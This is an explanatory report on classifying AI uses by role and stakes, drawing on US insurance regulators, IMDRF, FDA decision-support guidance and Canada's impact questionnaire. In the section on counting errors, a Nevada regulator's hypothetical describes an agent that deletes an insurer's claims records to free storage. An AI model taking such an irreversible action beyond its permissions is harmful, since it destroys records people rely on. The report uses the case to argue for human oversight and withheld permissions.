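# Sorting generative AI uses into informational, decision-support and action-taking tiers

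## The three tiers and the oversight attached to each

Before building or buying a generative AI application, many organisations decide how closely people must check its work. A common method is to sort proposed applications into three tiers by what their output does, and to set a level of human oversight for each tier. Informational applications inform a person, decision-support applications recommend a decision, and action-taking applications change something directly, for instance by sending a message or moving money.

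The scheme assigns a tier to each use case, meaning one application of an AI system to one task, for named users, with stated data and permissions. The tier belongs to the use case rather than the model because one model can serve many use cases. For example, a hypothetical insurer might buy access to one language model and plan three versions of a claims assistant.

In an informational use, the AI drafts, summarises, searches or explains, and nobody intends a particular decision to rest on its output. For example, an insurer's AI assistant might find the relevant policy wording and draft the letter to the customer, while the adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, decides what to pay and notes the reasons. In a decision-support use, the AI scores, ranks or recommends, and a person makes the decision. Here the assistant might read the claim file and recommend a payout of $4,200, which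 the adjuster accepts or changes. In an action-taking use, the AI itself changes something, such as a record, a payment, a message or a prescription. The assistant would then work out the sum and pay it. Many action-taking systems are agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and use software tools to act.

The scheme is widely used in many variants and has no single author or governing standard. US insurance regulators reached a version of it only recently. In December 2025, a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, was still seeking suggestions for defining "support", "augment" and "automate", according to minutes from NAIC (2025). NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), a form that several states began piloting with insurers, listed the levels of autonomy as "supportive, augmented,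 automated". The August papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) then defined support as providing information without suggesting a decision or action, augmentation as suggesting an answer to a human who is deciding, and automation as operating with no human intervention. These definitions match the three tiers almost exactly. They come from a draft that the regulators planned to consider for adoption in November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* points out that the document is neither a law nor a rating system.

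Other frameworks divide uses differently. In *Risk Tiering AI Use Case*, a guide from Google Cloud's security office, Kaganovich and Chuvakin (2026) call the tiers supportive, augmented and autonomous, and rate them low, moderate and critical. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (2025), written to inform an IEEE recommended practice, separates content that simulates perception (such as a deepfake video) from content that conveys knowledge, and puts recommendations and decisions in one class. The US state of Georgia rules out the top tier in the Georgia Technology Authority's *Mitigating the Risks of Generative AI*, which states that AI "should never have autonomous decision-making capabilities".

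Real products can fit more than one tier. In July 2026, the chief executive of a software vendor described a tool called Voltaire in Coverager, an insurance trade publication. Like the first version of the invented assistant, it retrieves policy language and drafts claim letters, but it doesn't determine coverage or issue payments. The insurer that deploys it still has to work out whether it counts as support, augmentation, automation, or some combination at different steps. A vendor has an interest in the lowest tier, but the tool is hard to classify because a letter that misquotes an exclusion may persuade a customer to drop a valid claim even though the software made no coverage decision.

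### An older model of automation

The tiers come partly from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the insurer, the stages are collecting the photographs and the repair estimate, working out which damage the policy covers, choosing a sum, and sending the money. Informational uses stay within gathering and analysis, decision-support uses extend to selecting a decision, and action-taking uses extend to carrying it out.

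Translating the older model into tiers loses information, because the model describes a task with four settings and a tier gives it only one label. Suppose two insurers use payment software. At the first, an adjuster chooses every sum and the software transfers it. At the second, the software also chooses the sum. Both uses are action-taking, but only the second insurer has handed the software the judgement that is most likely to go wrong. The single label also doesn't show where an error starts. If the software misreads a repair estimate during analysis, the payout it recommends will be wrong no matter how sensible the final step is.

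Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it. It is harder to tell from the stages how that activity will change. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, agreed with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can conflict with what observers see in real operations. The same caution applies to the tiers, which describe what the software does but not what the person working with it will do.

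### Role and stakes

A tier describes the role an AI's output plays in a process, which is to inform, recommend or act. It doesn't measure the stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong output can do, to how many people, and whether anyone can undo it. An assistant that summarises a patient's allergies for an emergency doctor only informs, but a mistake could kill the patient. An agent that books meeting rooms acts on its own and can do very little damage.

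Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, made a similar point to the NAIC working group in August 2026. He said that the type of technology, whether predictive, generative or agentic AI, does not indicate how much is at stake. An agentic tool that processes narrowly defined endorsements (amendments to an existing policy) may need less governance than one that pays claims. A tool that only extracts information from medical records for an underwriter, who decides whether to insure someone, calls for a meaningful review because more depends on the output.

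Organisations sort uses by role rather than by stakes mostly because they can identify the role early. A reviewer can tell a system's role from a one-page proposal. Judging the stakes takes longer because someone has to estimate how often the system will err, whom the errors will affect and what it would cost to correct them, and there is little data on any of this before launch. Role is also connected to harm, because when software only informs or recommends, a person has at least a chance to stop an error before it takes effect.

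In their draft form, the regulators judge a model's stakes partly by its role. When insurers count their models, NAIC tells them to treat those that augment or automate decisions about consumers as having direct consumer impact. A fuller definition in the same draft limits direct consumer impact to outputs that could create final outcomes for consumers, such as premiums or claim denials, and largely excludes back-office tools. A system that only informs falls outside the definition even if thousands of customers read its output.

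Sorting AI by its role worked tolerably well while companies kept it in modest roles. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey*, published in December 2022, covered a survey of car insurers in which 96 companies used AI or machine-learning models as an informational resource for claims adjusters. Fifty used them to determine settlement amounts, nine to approve claims, and none to deny them. Since then, the available tools have shifted towards taking action. Imsirovic cited work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents. Tools that change something in an external system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65% over 16 months. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. Insurers have been slower, and Imsirovic described most of their agentic systems as early pilots.

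Some schemes rate role and stakes separately and then combine them. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use a grid of three rows and three columns. The rows give the system's influence on the decision, compared with other evidence, and the columns give the consequence of a wrong decision. To judge consequence, a reviewer considers how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether anyone could detect the error in time. High influence with high consequence yields high risk, and low with low yields low. The grid is symmetrical, which has an awkward result: a system with low influence and grave consequences comes out as medium risk, exactly like a system with high influence and trivial consequences. The allergy summary and the room-booking agent could end up in the same cell of the ranking, although one of them plainly deserves more care. (Some companies go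 further and score their agents on several factors at once.)

### Forms of oversight

Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must accept each output or action before it takes effect. Under live supervision, or "human on the loop", the AI acts while a person watches and can stop it. Under after-the-fact review, a person checks all actions, or a sample of them, once they have taken effect.

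The loop phrases are popular, but their meanings are not very reliable. Kandikatla and Radeljić define a human on the loop as someone who supervises continuously and steps in when something looks abnormal. Kaganovich and Chuvakin describe this person as an auditor, which sounds much more like after-the-fact review. Kandikatla and Radeljić also have a "human in command", who holds final authority over the system and can suspend its use. A company that writes "human on the loop" into a policy should therefore state what the person checks and when.

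Under the usual rough mapping of tiers to oversight, the user reads an informational output before relying on it, and ordinary data-handling rules apply. A decision-support use gets prior approval. An action-taking use gets live supervision or after-the-fact review, within limits that the software enforces, such as a cap on payment size. The organisation also logs every action, keeps a means of shutting the system down, and may require prior approval for the most serious actions. Imsirovic recommended deciding this action by action, since looking up a policy is different from changing its coverage or paying out money.

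In this mapping, people check individual outputs most formally in the decision-support tier. In the action-taking tier, technical limits replace much of that checking, because an adjuster who had to approve every payment would cancel out most of the saving from automation. Kandikatla and Radeljić instead start from risk and increase human control as it rises. Oversight moves from supervision to approval, and at the highest risk a human makes the decision with the AI's help. In their example of a bank that uses AI to automate credit approval, they rate both influence and consequence as high, and have a loan officer review each recommendation and make the final decision. This in effect turns a risky action-taking use back into decision support.

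That remedy depends on the loan officer's attention. Kaganovich and Chuvakin name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as the main risk of their augmented tier. People "rubber-stamp outputs", above all when the AI presents them persuasively. They suggest making the system cite its sources, answer only from approved material, justify each recommendation and flag those in which it has low confidence. These measures give a reviewer something to check against, but they help less when the system presents an error with a plausible justification and high confidence. Kaganovich and Chuvakin also warn against relying on a system to escalate to a human whenever it is unsure. They argue that a reviewer who lacks the competence or time to assess an output adds nothing, and that the system is then effectively autonomous.

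Organisations can claim this kind of oversight more easily than they can demonstrate it. Imsirovic told the regulators that the most consistent answer he hears from insurers about governance is that a human is in the loop. Most of those answers came in conversation, and he had seen little documentation. As evidence, he would look for a real case where an employee disputed the system's output, overrode it or halted the work.

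### The review before building

The sorting is part of a wider review, which some governments require before they spend any money. The California Department of Technology's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package* directs state bodies to assess a generative AI use case before procuring it, and to consult the department if the risk is moderate or high. The steps are similar across organisations.

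The review starts with an entry in a register, because staff often adopt tools without asking and an organisation cannot oversee tools it does not know about. The entry needs to describe the use case. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026), which draws on 62 interviews with data and technology executives, recommends recording the tool's underlying model, the data it connects to, who may use it and for what, where a human must review its work, who is accountable and, for agents, which permissions they hold. For the insurer's payment assistant, the entry might state that it pays household claims for water damage, that twelve adjusters use it, that it can read policies and claim files, and that it can send up to $1,000 to a bank account already on file.

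The reviewer uses the description to assign a tier before considering controls, because NAIC asks insurers for inherent risk, which is the risk without controls. An insurer that rated its payment assistant as low risk because adjusters would catch the mistakes would be assuming that their review works, which it still needs to check. Controls should then depend on both the tier and the stakes. For the payment assistant, they include the payment cap, the log, and the sample that a senior adjuster rereads each week. One named person is then accountable for the use case.

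The last step, and the easiest to skip, is to list in advance the changes that will reopen the decision, which Imsirovic called revalidation triggers. For the payment assistant, these could include a higher cap, a new type of claim, access to another database, a jump in volume, or a vendor's update to the model. Without such a list, a use case tends to drift into a higher tier. Van der Meulen and colleagues call this "autonomy creep", in which an organisation delegates one more task at a time to its agents and never revisits who oversees the whole. In Imsirovic's account, a pilot works, its use spreads, and the company notices only later that the process around the tool has not kept up.

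A company's approval of a model doesn't cover every way of running it, because the same model can pose a different risk when it is run differently. Imsirovic reported that when the AI Security Institute tested leading models on multistep cyberattacks, raising their computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by 59% without any retraining.

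### Counting the errors that get through

Neither the tier nor the form of oversight reveals how many mistakes will reach customers. A simple formula gives an estimate:

uncaught errors = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a human reviewer notices and corrects. In a hypothetical example, the insurer's assistant recommends payouts on 10,000 claims and gets 3% of them wrong, producing 300 wrong recommendations. Adjusters who catch 70% of these let 90 through, while adjusters who catch 20% let 240 through. Both groups work under prior approval, so their oversight looks identical on paper. To find out which group it has, the insurer has to measure the catch rate, as experimenters have done by deliberately showing reviewers wrong advice.

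The formula also shows that a more accurate model can barely reduce uncaught errors if reviewers become less careful. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 3% to 1%, but the adjusters relax because they see fewer mistakes, and their catch rate drops from 70% to 20%. Of the 100 wrong recommendations, 80 now go uncaught, compared with 90 before.

After-the-fact review has an even lower catch rate. If a senior adjuster rereads a random 5% of automatic payments and spots nine in ten of the errors among them, the review catches 4.5% of all errors, or about 14 of 300 wrong payments. The sample corrects very few individual mistakes, but it is still useful because it lets the insurer estimate the error rate and gives it a reason to stop the system if that rate climbs. A mistake found after payment counts as caught only if the insurer can recover the money.

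Multiplying the number of uncaught errors by the cost of each one lets us compare the tiers. Here the insurer drafts many letters and lets its software pay a few minor claims.

| Invented use case | Cases a year | Error rate | Catch rate | Uncaught errors | Cost per error | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters (informational) | 200,000 | 3% | 20% | 4,800 | $150 | $720,000 |
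| Paying small claims (action-taking) | 5,000 | 2% | 40% | 60 | $1,000 | $60,000 |

The use in the lowest tier costs twelve times as much as the use in the highest. The two costs would be equal only if the payment tool's average error cost $12,000. Volume accounts for most of the difference in this example, but the tier does not record it. The regulators' draft does require insurers to state whether systems with direct consumer impact handle high volumes, whether a human is in the loop, and how the company finds and resolves errors.

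An average cost per error is useful when errors are numerous and similar in size, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov, a regulator from Nevada, contrasted a chatbot that gives customers false information, which an employee can later correct, with an agent that deletes an insurer's claims records to free storage space. The company might never recover from losing those records. For a use case like that, an insurer would do better to withhold permission to delete than to estimate how often someone would notice in time.

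## Medical software that informs, guides or makes clinical decisions

Medical regulators were classifying software by both its role and the stakes long before companies began sorting language models. In September 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, approved *Software as a Medical Device*, a framework for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. According to National Law Review, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) led the working group, which included regulators from seven other countries and several industry bodies. The framework doesn't replace any country's own rules, but it gave regulators a shared vocabulary, and the FDA still refers developers to it.

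### Role and condition in one grid

IMDRF sorts software by how much its information matters to a healthcare decision and how serious the patient's condition is. The first factor is close to the software's role, and the second is a rough measure of the stakes.

The software's role has three levels. Software informs clinical management if its information "will not trigger an immediate or near term action", for example by listing treatment options or gathering a patient's data in one place. Software drives clinical management if clinicians use its information to guide the next test or treatment, for example by helping them reach a diagnosis or detecting early signs of disease. Software treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its information immediately or soon, or if it delivers therapy through another device.

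These levels resemble the informational, decision-support and action-taking tiers, but the top level covers more than the action-taking tier. A program that reads a brain scan and reports which type of stroke a patient has belongs in IMDRF's top level, treating or diagnosing, because urgent treatment depends on the answer. An insurer using the three tiers would probably call the same program decision support, since a doctor still has to give the drug.

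The patient's condition also has three levels. It is critical if accurate or timely care is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if the patient is not fragile and a delay of hours doesn't normally matter, but either accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely care is important to prevent irreversible harm. It is non-serious if the illness progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. Combining the two factors gives four categories, with IV the highest.

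| Patient's condition | Software informs | Software drives care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

The categories in the table follow a simple formula. The software's role is scored from 1 (inform) to 3 (treat or diagnose) and the condition from 1 (non-serious) to 3 (critical), and the category is the sum of the two scores minus two. The only exception is software that informs decisions about a non-serious condition, where the formula gives zero but IMDRF assigns category I. One step up in role therefore has the same effect on the category as one step up in severity.

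Category II includes software in all three roles. Some drives care in a serious condition, such as IMDRF's example of a program that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat. Some only informs care in a critical condition, such as a hypothetical tool that collects the treatment options for a rare cancer for a case meeting the following week. Some treats a non-serious condition, such as a hypothetical app that delivers relaxation therapy for migraine. A reviewer who knows only the role cannot assign the category, because informing can mean I or II, driving can mean I, II or III, and treating or diagnosing can mean II, III or IV.

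Two of IMDRF's own examples, both in category III, show how a more direct role in care can offset a less serious condition. One program plans radiation treatment by calculating settings for a particular tumour and patient. It drives care because it supports the use of another device, and the condition is critical. The other program plays sounds to reduce the effects of tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. It delivers the therapy itself, and IMDRF classes the condition as serious. An error in the radiation plan could leave a cancer untreated or damage healthy tissue, while an error in the sound therapy would most likely leave the ringing as it was. The shared category doesn't reflect this difference, a weakness also found in Kandikatla and Radeljić's symmetrical grid.

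IMDRF's definition of informing excludes software whose output leads to near-term action. An assistant that summarises a patient's allergies for an emergency doctor informs in the everyday sense, but the doctor may prescribe within minutes, so the assistant doesn't fit the definition. It would more plausibly count as driving care in a critical condition, which is category III. The same summary for a routine check-up would be category I. An organisation that borrows the word "inform" without the condition about timing would treat both summaries as informing.

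IMDRF puts software that covers several conditions in the highest category that any of them would give it. For example, a program that combines laboratory tests to recommend diagnoses relating to kidney function, cardiac risk and anaemia goes into category II because some of these uses are serious, even though others may be non-serious. Under the same rule, a general medical chatbot whose maker offered it for any condition would belong in category II at least, even if most users asked about colds.

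The software's category depends on how the manufacturer describes its intended use. A manufacturer can lower the category by narrowing that description, but clinicians may then use the product more widely than described. IMDRF tells manufacturers to reconsider the category when they change the description, but a change in how people use the same software is easier to miss.

The framework also has no separate factor for the catch rate. IMDRF lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to detect an error among the things that affect patient safety, but the grid reflects them only indirectly, through the assumption that people have more chance to notice a mistake when a condition develops slowly. For the same reason, IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without specialist support.

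### Patients whom the reviewer never sees

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (January 2025) supplements the grid without replacing it or adding new categories, and it also covers software inside hardware devices. It lists features that a manufacturer should describe before anyone assigns a category, including who will use the software, at what point in a patient's care, and how the software will change after release.

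IMDRF divides the autonomy of medical software into four degrees. Non-autonomous software gives a person something to consider. Supervised software affects care without anyone's approval, though a person watches and can stop it. Autonomous software affects care without user intervention. Conditionally autonomous software does so only for certain results. For example, a program might clear normal findings by itself and send abnormal ones to a clinician.

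Conditional autonomy is easy to mistake for decision support, as IMDRF's longest example shows. The software searches health records for adults who may have prediabetes and shows a clinician those who score above a threshold. The clinician reviews these patients and decides on further tests. But the clinician never hears about the patients below the threshold, so the software in effect decides that they need no review.

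Suppose 1,000 of a clinic's patients have prediabetes and the software flags 850 of them. However carefully clinicians review the flagged patients, they will miss the other 150 unless someone notices the problem by another route. IMDRF considers this risk fairly low because a missed case of prediabetes is unlikely to cause death or irreversible decline, and routine care offers other chances to spot it. The same design would be far more dangerous in software that chose which patients with possible cancer a specialist should see.

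IMDRF concludes that adding a trained user doesn't always raise or lower the hazards of medical software by itself. It compares two versions of software that tracks trends in heart-failure patients, one for patients alone and one that their clinicians also use. Clinicians can interpret the trends better and don't have to wait for patients to report a problem, but the second version must also convey the data properly to two very different groups of readers.

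The 2025 document also recommends assessing risk before considering controls, as the US insurance regulators do. Since experts have no agreed way to estimate how often software will fail, IMDRF suggests setting the probability of failure to 1 and examining the consequences. In the formula for uncaught errors, this means assuming that the output is wrong and asking who or what would stop it from harming the patient. The method is good at identifying products whose failures nothing else would catch, but it can't show which of two products fails more often.

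### When US law exempts decision support

The FDA has to answer a blunter question than IMDRF, which is whether a piece of software is a medical device at all. In December 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. The FDA issued drafts explaining the exclusion in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in 2022, as Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, recount. It revised that version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction later that month. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is not binding, but it tells developers how the agency reads the law. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these criteria:

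- Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
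- It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs, so different inputs can change its legal status even when its role stays the same. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on symptoms and recent hospital stays can avoid FDA enforcement. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. Similarly, a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.

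As a result, the US boundary doesn't follow IMDRF's ranking of impact. IMDRF puts software that counts cells in images of body fluids in category I, the lowest, but the FDA treats very similar software as a device because it analyses a medical image. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer can fall outside device regulation, although it would be in at least category II on IMDRF's grid if cancer counts as critical. The FDA notes that it has regulated image and signal software for many years. There is also a practical argument for the distinction, since an oncologist can read a clinical trial but can't easily redo an image analysis by eye.

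The fourth criterion, independent review, is the closest to a test of whether oversight will work. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should cover the data behind the software and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether these apply to their patients. The output should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA warns against information overload and wants the details most important to the decision to come first.

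Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the doctor can see. One program uses the patient's diagnosis and demographics to rank chemotherapy drugs by the outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It passes because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies those that best match the patient. The other program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it fails and is a device because it withholds the full reports and doesn't show which studies match the patient most closely. The comparison doesn't consider the quality of the rankings.

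Training software on a large dataset doesn't remove the need for this information. In another example, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails the test because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, how the training cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the advice.

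The FDA does not accept that a doctor can independently review software's advice on a critical, urgent decision, because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may therefore escape enforcement, while software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours may not. The 2022 guidance applied this limit under the recommendation criterion, and the revised guidance applies it under the independent review criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that it is still unclear which decisions count as time-critical.

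Regulators can disagree even about a specific product. Both documents describe, in almost the same words, software that helps diabetic patients calculate an insulin dose before a meal. IMDRF places it in category II because it considers the condition not normally time-critical. The FDA says the software supports time-critical decisions and fails the independent-review test. The software also falls outside the exemption because it advises patients, and the exemption covers only advice to professionals. If IMDRF had accepted the FDA's view of the timing and called the situation critical, its grid would have put the calculator in category III.

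### One recommendation or a list

In 2022, the FDA guarded against over-reliance mainly by requiring software to list options. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment failed the recommendation criterion because of automation bias. As an excerpt in JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* shows, the agency thought users would more readily accept a single output as correct without weighing other information.

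Developers and their lawyers objected that medicine often has one right answer. Covington says the rule seemed to demand a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. Frier Levitt, another law firm, reports criticism that the rule forced developers to build in "artificial choice" where guidelines recommended a single best path. Sidley (2022) argued that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good. If a patient's symptoms clearly indicate one disease and the software adds two improbable ones to satisfy a regulator, a cautious doctor may order tests for all three.

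Sidley also argued, less convincingly, that Congress can't have regarded automation bias as disqualifying, because all decision support involves automation. But Congress made the exemption depend on professionals not relying primarily on the software, which is effectively a concern about over-reliance. The better objection is that the law doesn't say a list would prevent over-reliance.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition asked the FDA to withdraw its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). The group wanted the agency to confirm that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment (MedTech Dive). The FDA denied a petition in January 2025, then loosened some of the positions it had just defended (National Law Review).

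Under the January 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course of care, and one that estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant. The stakes in the transplant example are very high, but doctors have time to consider the estimate before they operate. The agency still reads the law to mean that a single specific output fails the recommendation criterion, and it could reverse its enforcement policy more easily than Congress could change the statute.

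The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", which is a bigger gap than it may seem. A single recommendation is harmless when there is only one good option but dangerous when the software has wrongly ruled out others, and the doctor sees one confident answer in both cases. A developer can show that a guideline supports a single treatment for a given diagnosis, but it's much harder to show in advance that the software will always recognise the patients who are exceptions.

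Neither version of the policy has much evidence behind it. Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with one aeronautics paper from 2004. In the new version, the FDA says that urgency worsens automation bias but no longer compares a single output with a list. The list rule may never have offered much protection, since the FDA accepts ranked lists and a hurried doctor can take the top option. Trials of doctors given wrong AI advice test the concern more directly than arguments about format do.

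### When a language model writes the explanation

Congress wrote the independent-review test in 2016, before hospitals used large language models. Covington complains, almost correctly, that the FDA's 2026 guidance does not address AI, including chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals. The guidance mentions AI and machine learning only as examples of methods that a developer might summarise for users. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA asks whether the professional can understand the basis of the recommendation, whatever technique the software uses.

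An older program that matches a patient with kidney disease to a treatment guideline applies fixed rules, and it can display them beside the patient's test results so that the doctor can read the rules that produced the recommendation. A language model generates both its recommendation and its explanation as text, and the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation. For example, the explanation might cite a suitable guideline even though the model recommended the drug because it misread a laboratory value.

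Doctors can independently review a language model's advice by checking the evidence for it, but not by reading the model's account of its own reasoning. A doctor can look up whether the cited guideline exists and is current, whether it recommends this drug for this kind of patient, and whether the facts in the explanation match the patient's record. If all of this holds, the doctor has grounds for the decision that don't depend on how the model works. This reading also fits the FDA's examples more naturally, because the doctors in them judge studies and patient data rather than code.

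Omissions are harder to catch. A model might recommend an antibiotic, cite the right guideline, and correctly list the patient's symptoms and recent hospital stay, but leave out a scanned letter from another hospital that records a severe reaction to that drug. A doctor who checks the explanation will find every sentence true and still approve a dangerous prescription, unless they open the full record and find the letter. The FDA wants software to flag missing data and recommends inputs that leave out nothing material, but software can't flag a document it has overlooked.

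Good prose can also make a system look easier to check than it is. IMDRF distinguishes software whose logic and output users can evaluate, software they can partly evaluate, and black boxes they can't evaluate. A language model that writes a clear rationale seems to belong in the first group, but the process behind its advice may be a black box. A hospital should classify the model by what its doctors can verify against other sources.

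Developers can make it easier for doctors to check the basis for a recommendation. They can let fixed rules choose the treatment and use the language model only to phrase the result. The rules are then the basis, and the doctor can read them. If the model has to make the recommendation itself, ordinary software can fetch the guideline passage and the relevant record entries and show them word for word next to the model's text. The doctor then doesn't have to check one paraphrase against another, though documents that the search missed still won't appear.

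Checking recommendations also takes time, possibly much of the time the software was supposed to save. A doctor who receives 30 recommendations a day and spends four minutes verifying each will spend two hours on it. If the clinic allows only 30 seconds for each, the doctor can read the explanation but can't do much to verify it. The software could have the same legal status in both cases, because the statutory test concerns what the maker intends it to make possible.

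The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to show that their product meets the criterion, but it doesn't ask them to report how often doctors catch the product's errors. A hospital would have to measure that itself, giving its doctors no more time than they normally have.

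## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated government decisions

Canada's federal government also considers both role and stakes, but it uses a long questionnaire instead of a small grid. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision, so the estimated stakes limit the role a department can give the software.

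The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, maintains the directive and the questionnaire. It amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026, to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts a US AI risk management framework to Canadian rules.

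### Which systems the directive covers

The directive covers administrative decisions, which are those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a permit, paying a benefit or admitting a person to Canada. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when software only gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary while the officer is deciding. It therefore covers some uses that look informational.

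The directive covers only software that assists or replaces human judgement. That includes a language model that summarises an applicant's file for an officer, but not a program that automatically rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age limit. The distinction is reasonable, since an age limit leaves little to interpret, while a summary depends on choosing what to leave out. But the age check can still harm someone whose birth date is wrong in the database, and the directive's safeguards won't apply.

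Whether the rules cover a use of generative AI depends on what the output is for. They cover a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers, and the summarising of a client's file to help determine eligibility. They don't cover a chatbot that directs the public to government websites, or the summarising of an unclassified news article for colleagues. Brainstorming, research and drafting are also exempt if they don't affect anyone's rights or interests. These examples don't show whether a chatbot that explains eligibility to the public is covered. A wrong answer from it could persuade someone not to apply, in which case no officer would make a decision.

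The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It doesn't cover national security systems or the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and is exempt under its own founding law. Pilots are covered if they affect real clients, meaning the people or businesses that a decision concerns. A system that predates April 2020 is covered only once a department significantly modifies it, for example by upgrading its analytical abilities or applying it to a new group of people. Retraining a model counts as a significant modification only if it significantly changes how the system works.

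Uses outside the directive are still subject to other federal rules, such as those on privacy and security, and to separate guidance on generative AI. In that guidance, the Government of Canada (2024) tells institutions to evaluate tools for their potential to help employees, not replace them. Its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that a person confirm any agent action that changes a system's state, such as spending money or updating a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially easy to reverse. Departments must also check whether the directive applies to the agent.

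### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. The risk questions fall into six areas, and their points add up to the raw impact score. The table gives the maximum for each area, as published in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The last column shows the scores for a hypothetical language model that summarises disability benefit applications for the officer who decides eligibility.

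| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 96 |

The project questions cover why the department wants to automate and whether the clients are vulnerable. The system and algorithm questions are about what the software can do, who built it and whether anyone can explain its outputs. The decision question is about the kind of decision and the line of business. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether those effects can be reversed. The data questions cover personal information, security classification and the department's efforts to reduce bias.

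The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75%, and level IV from 76% to 100%. The disability-benefit tool scores 96 out of 169, or 57%, which puts it at level III.

The department can then take 15% off its raw score if it earns at least 80% of the points on the mitigation questions, which means 62 or more out of 77. These questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness (including audit trails and ways to appeal) and privacy. The deduction lowers the disability-benefit tool's score from 96 to 81.6, or 48%, which moves the tool down to level II.

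That drop matters because the requirement for a human decision begins at level III. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 falls below level III if it earns the deduction. The US insurance regulators and IMDRF both ask for an assessment of risk before controls, partly to avoid this problem. Canada instead lets the controls a department reports help determine which controls it needs. The areas other than consultation are worth 67 points, so a department could earn the deduction without any points for consultation.

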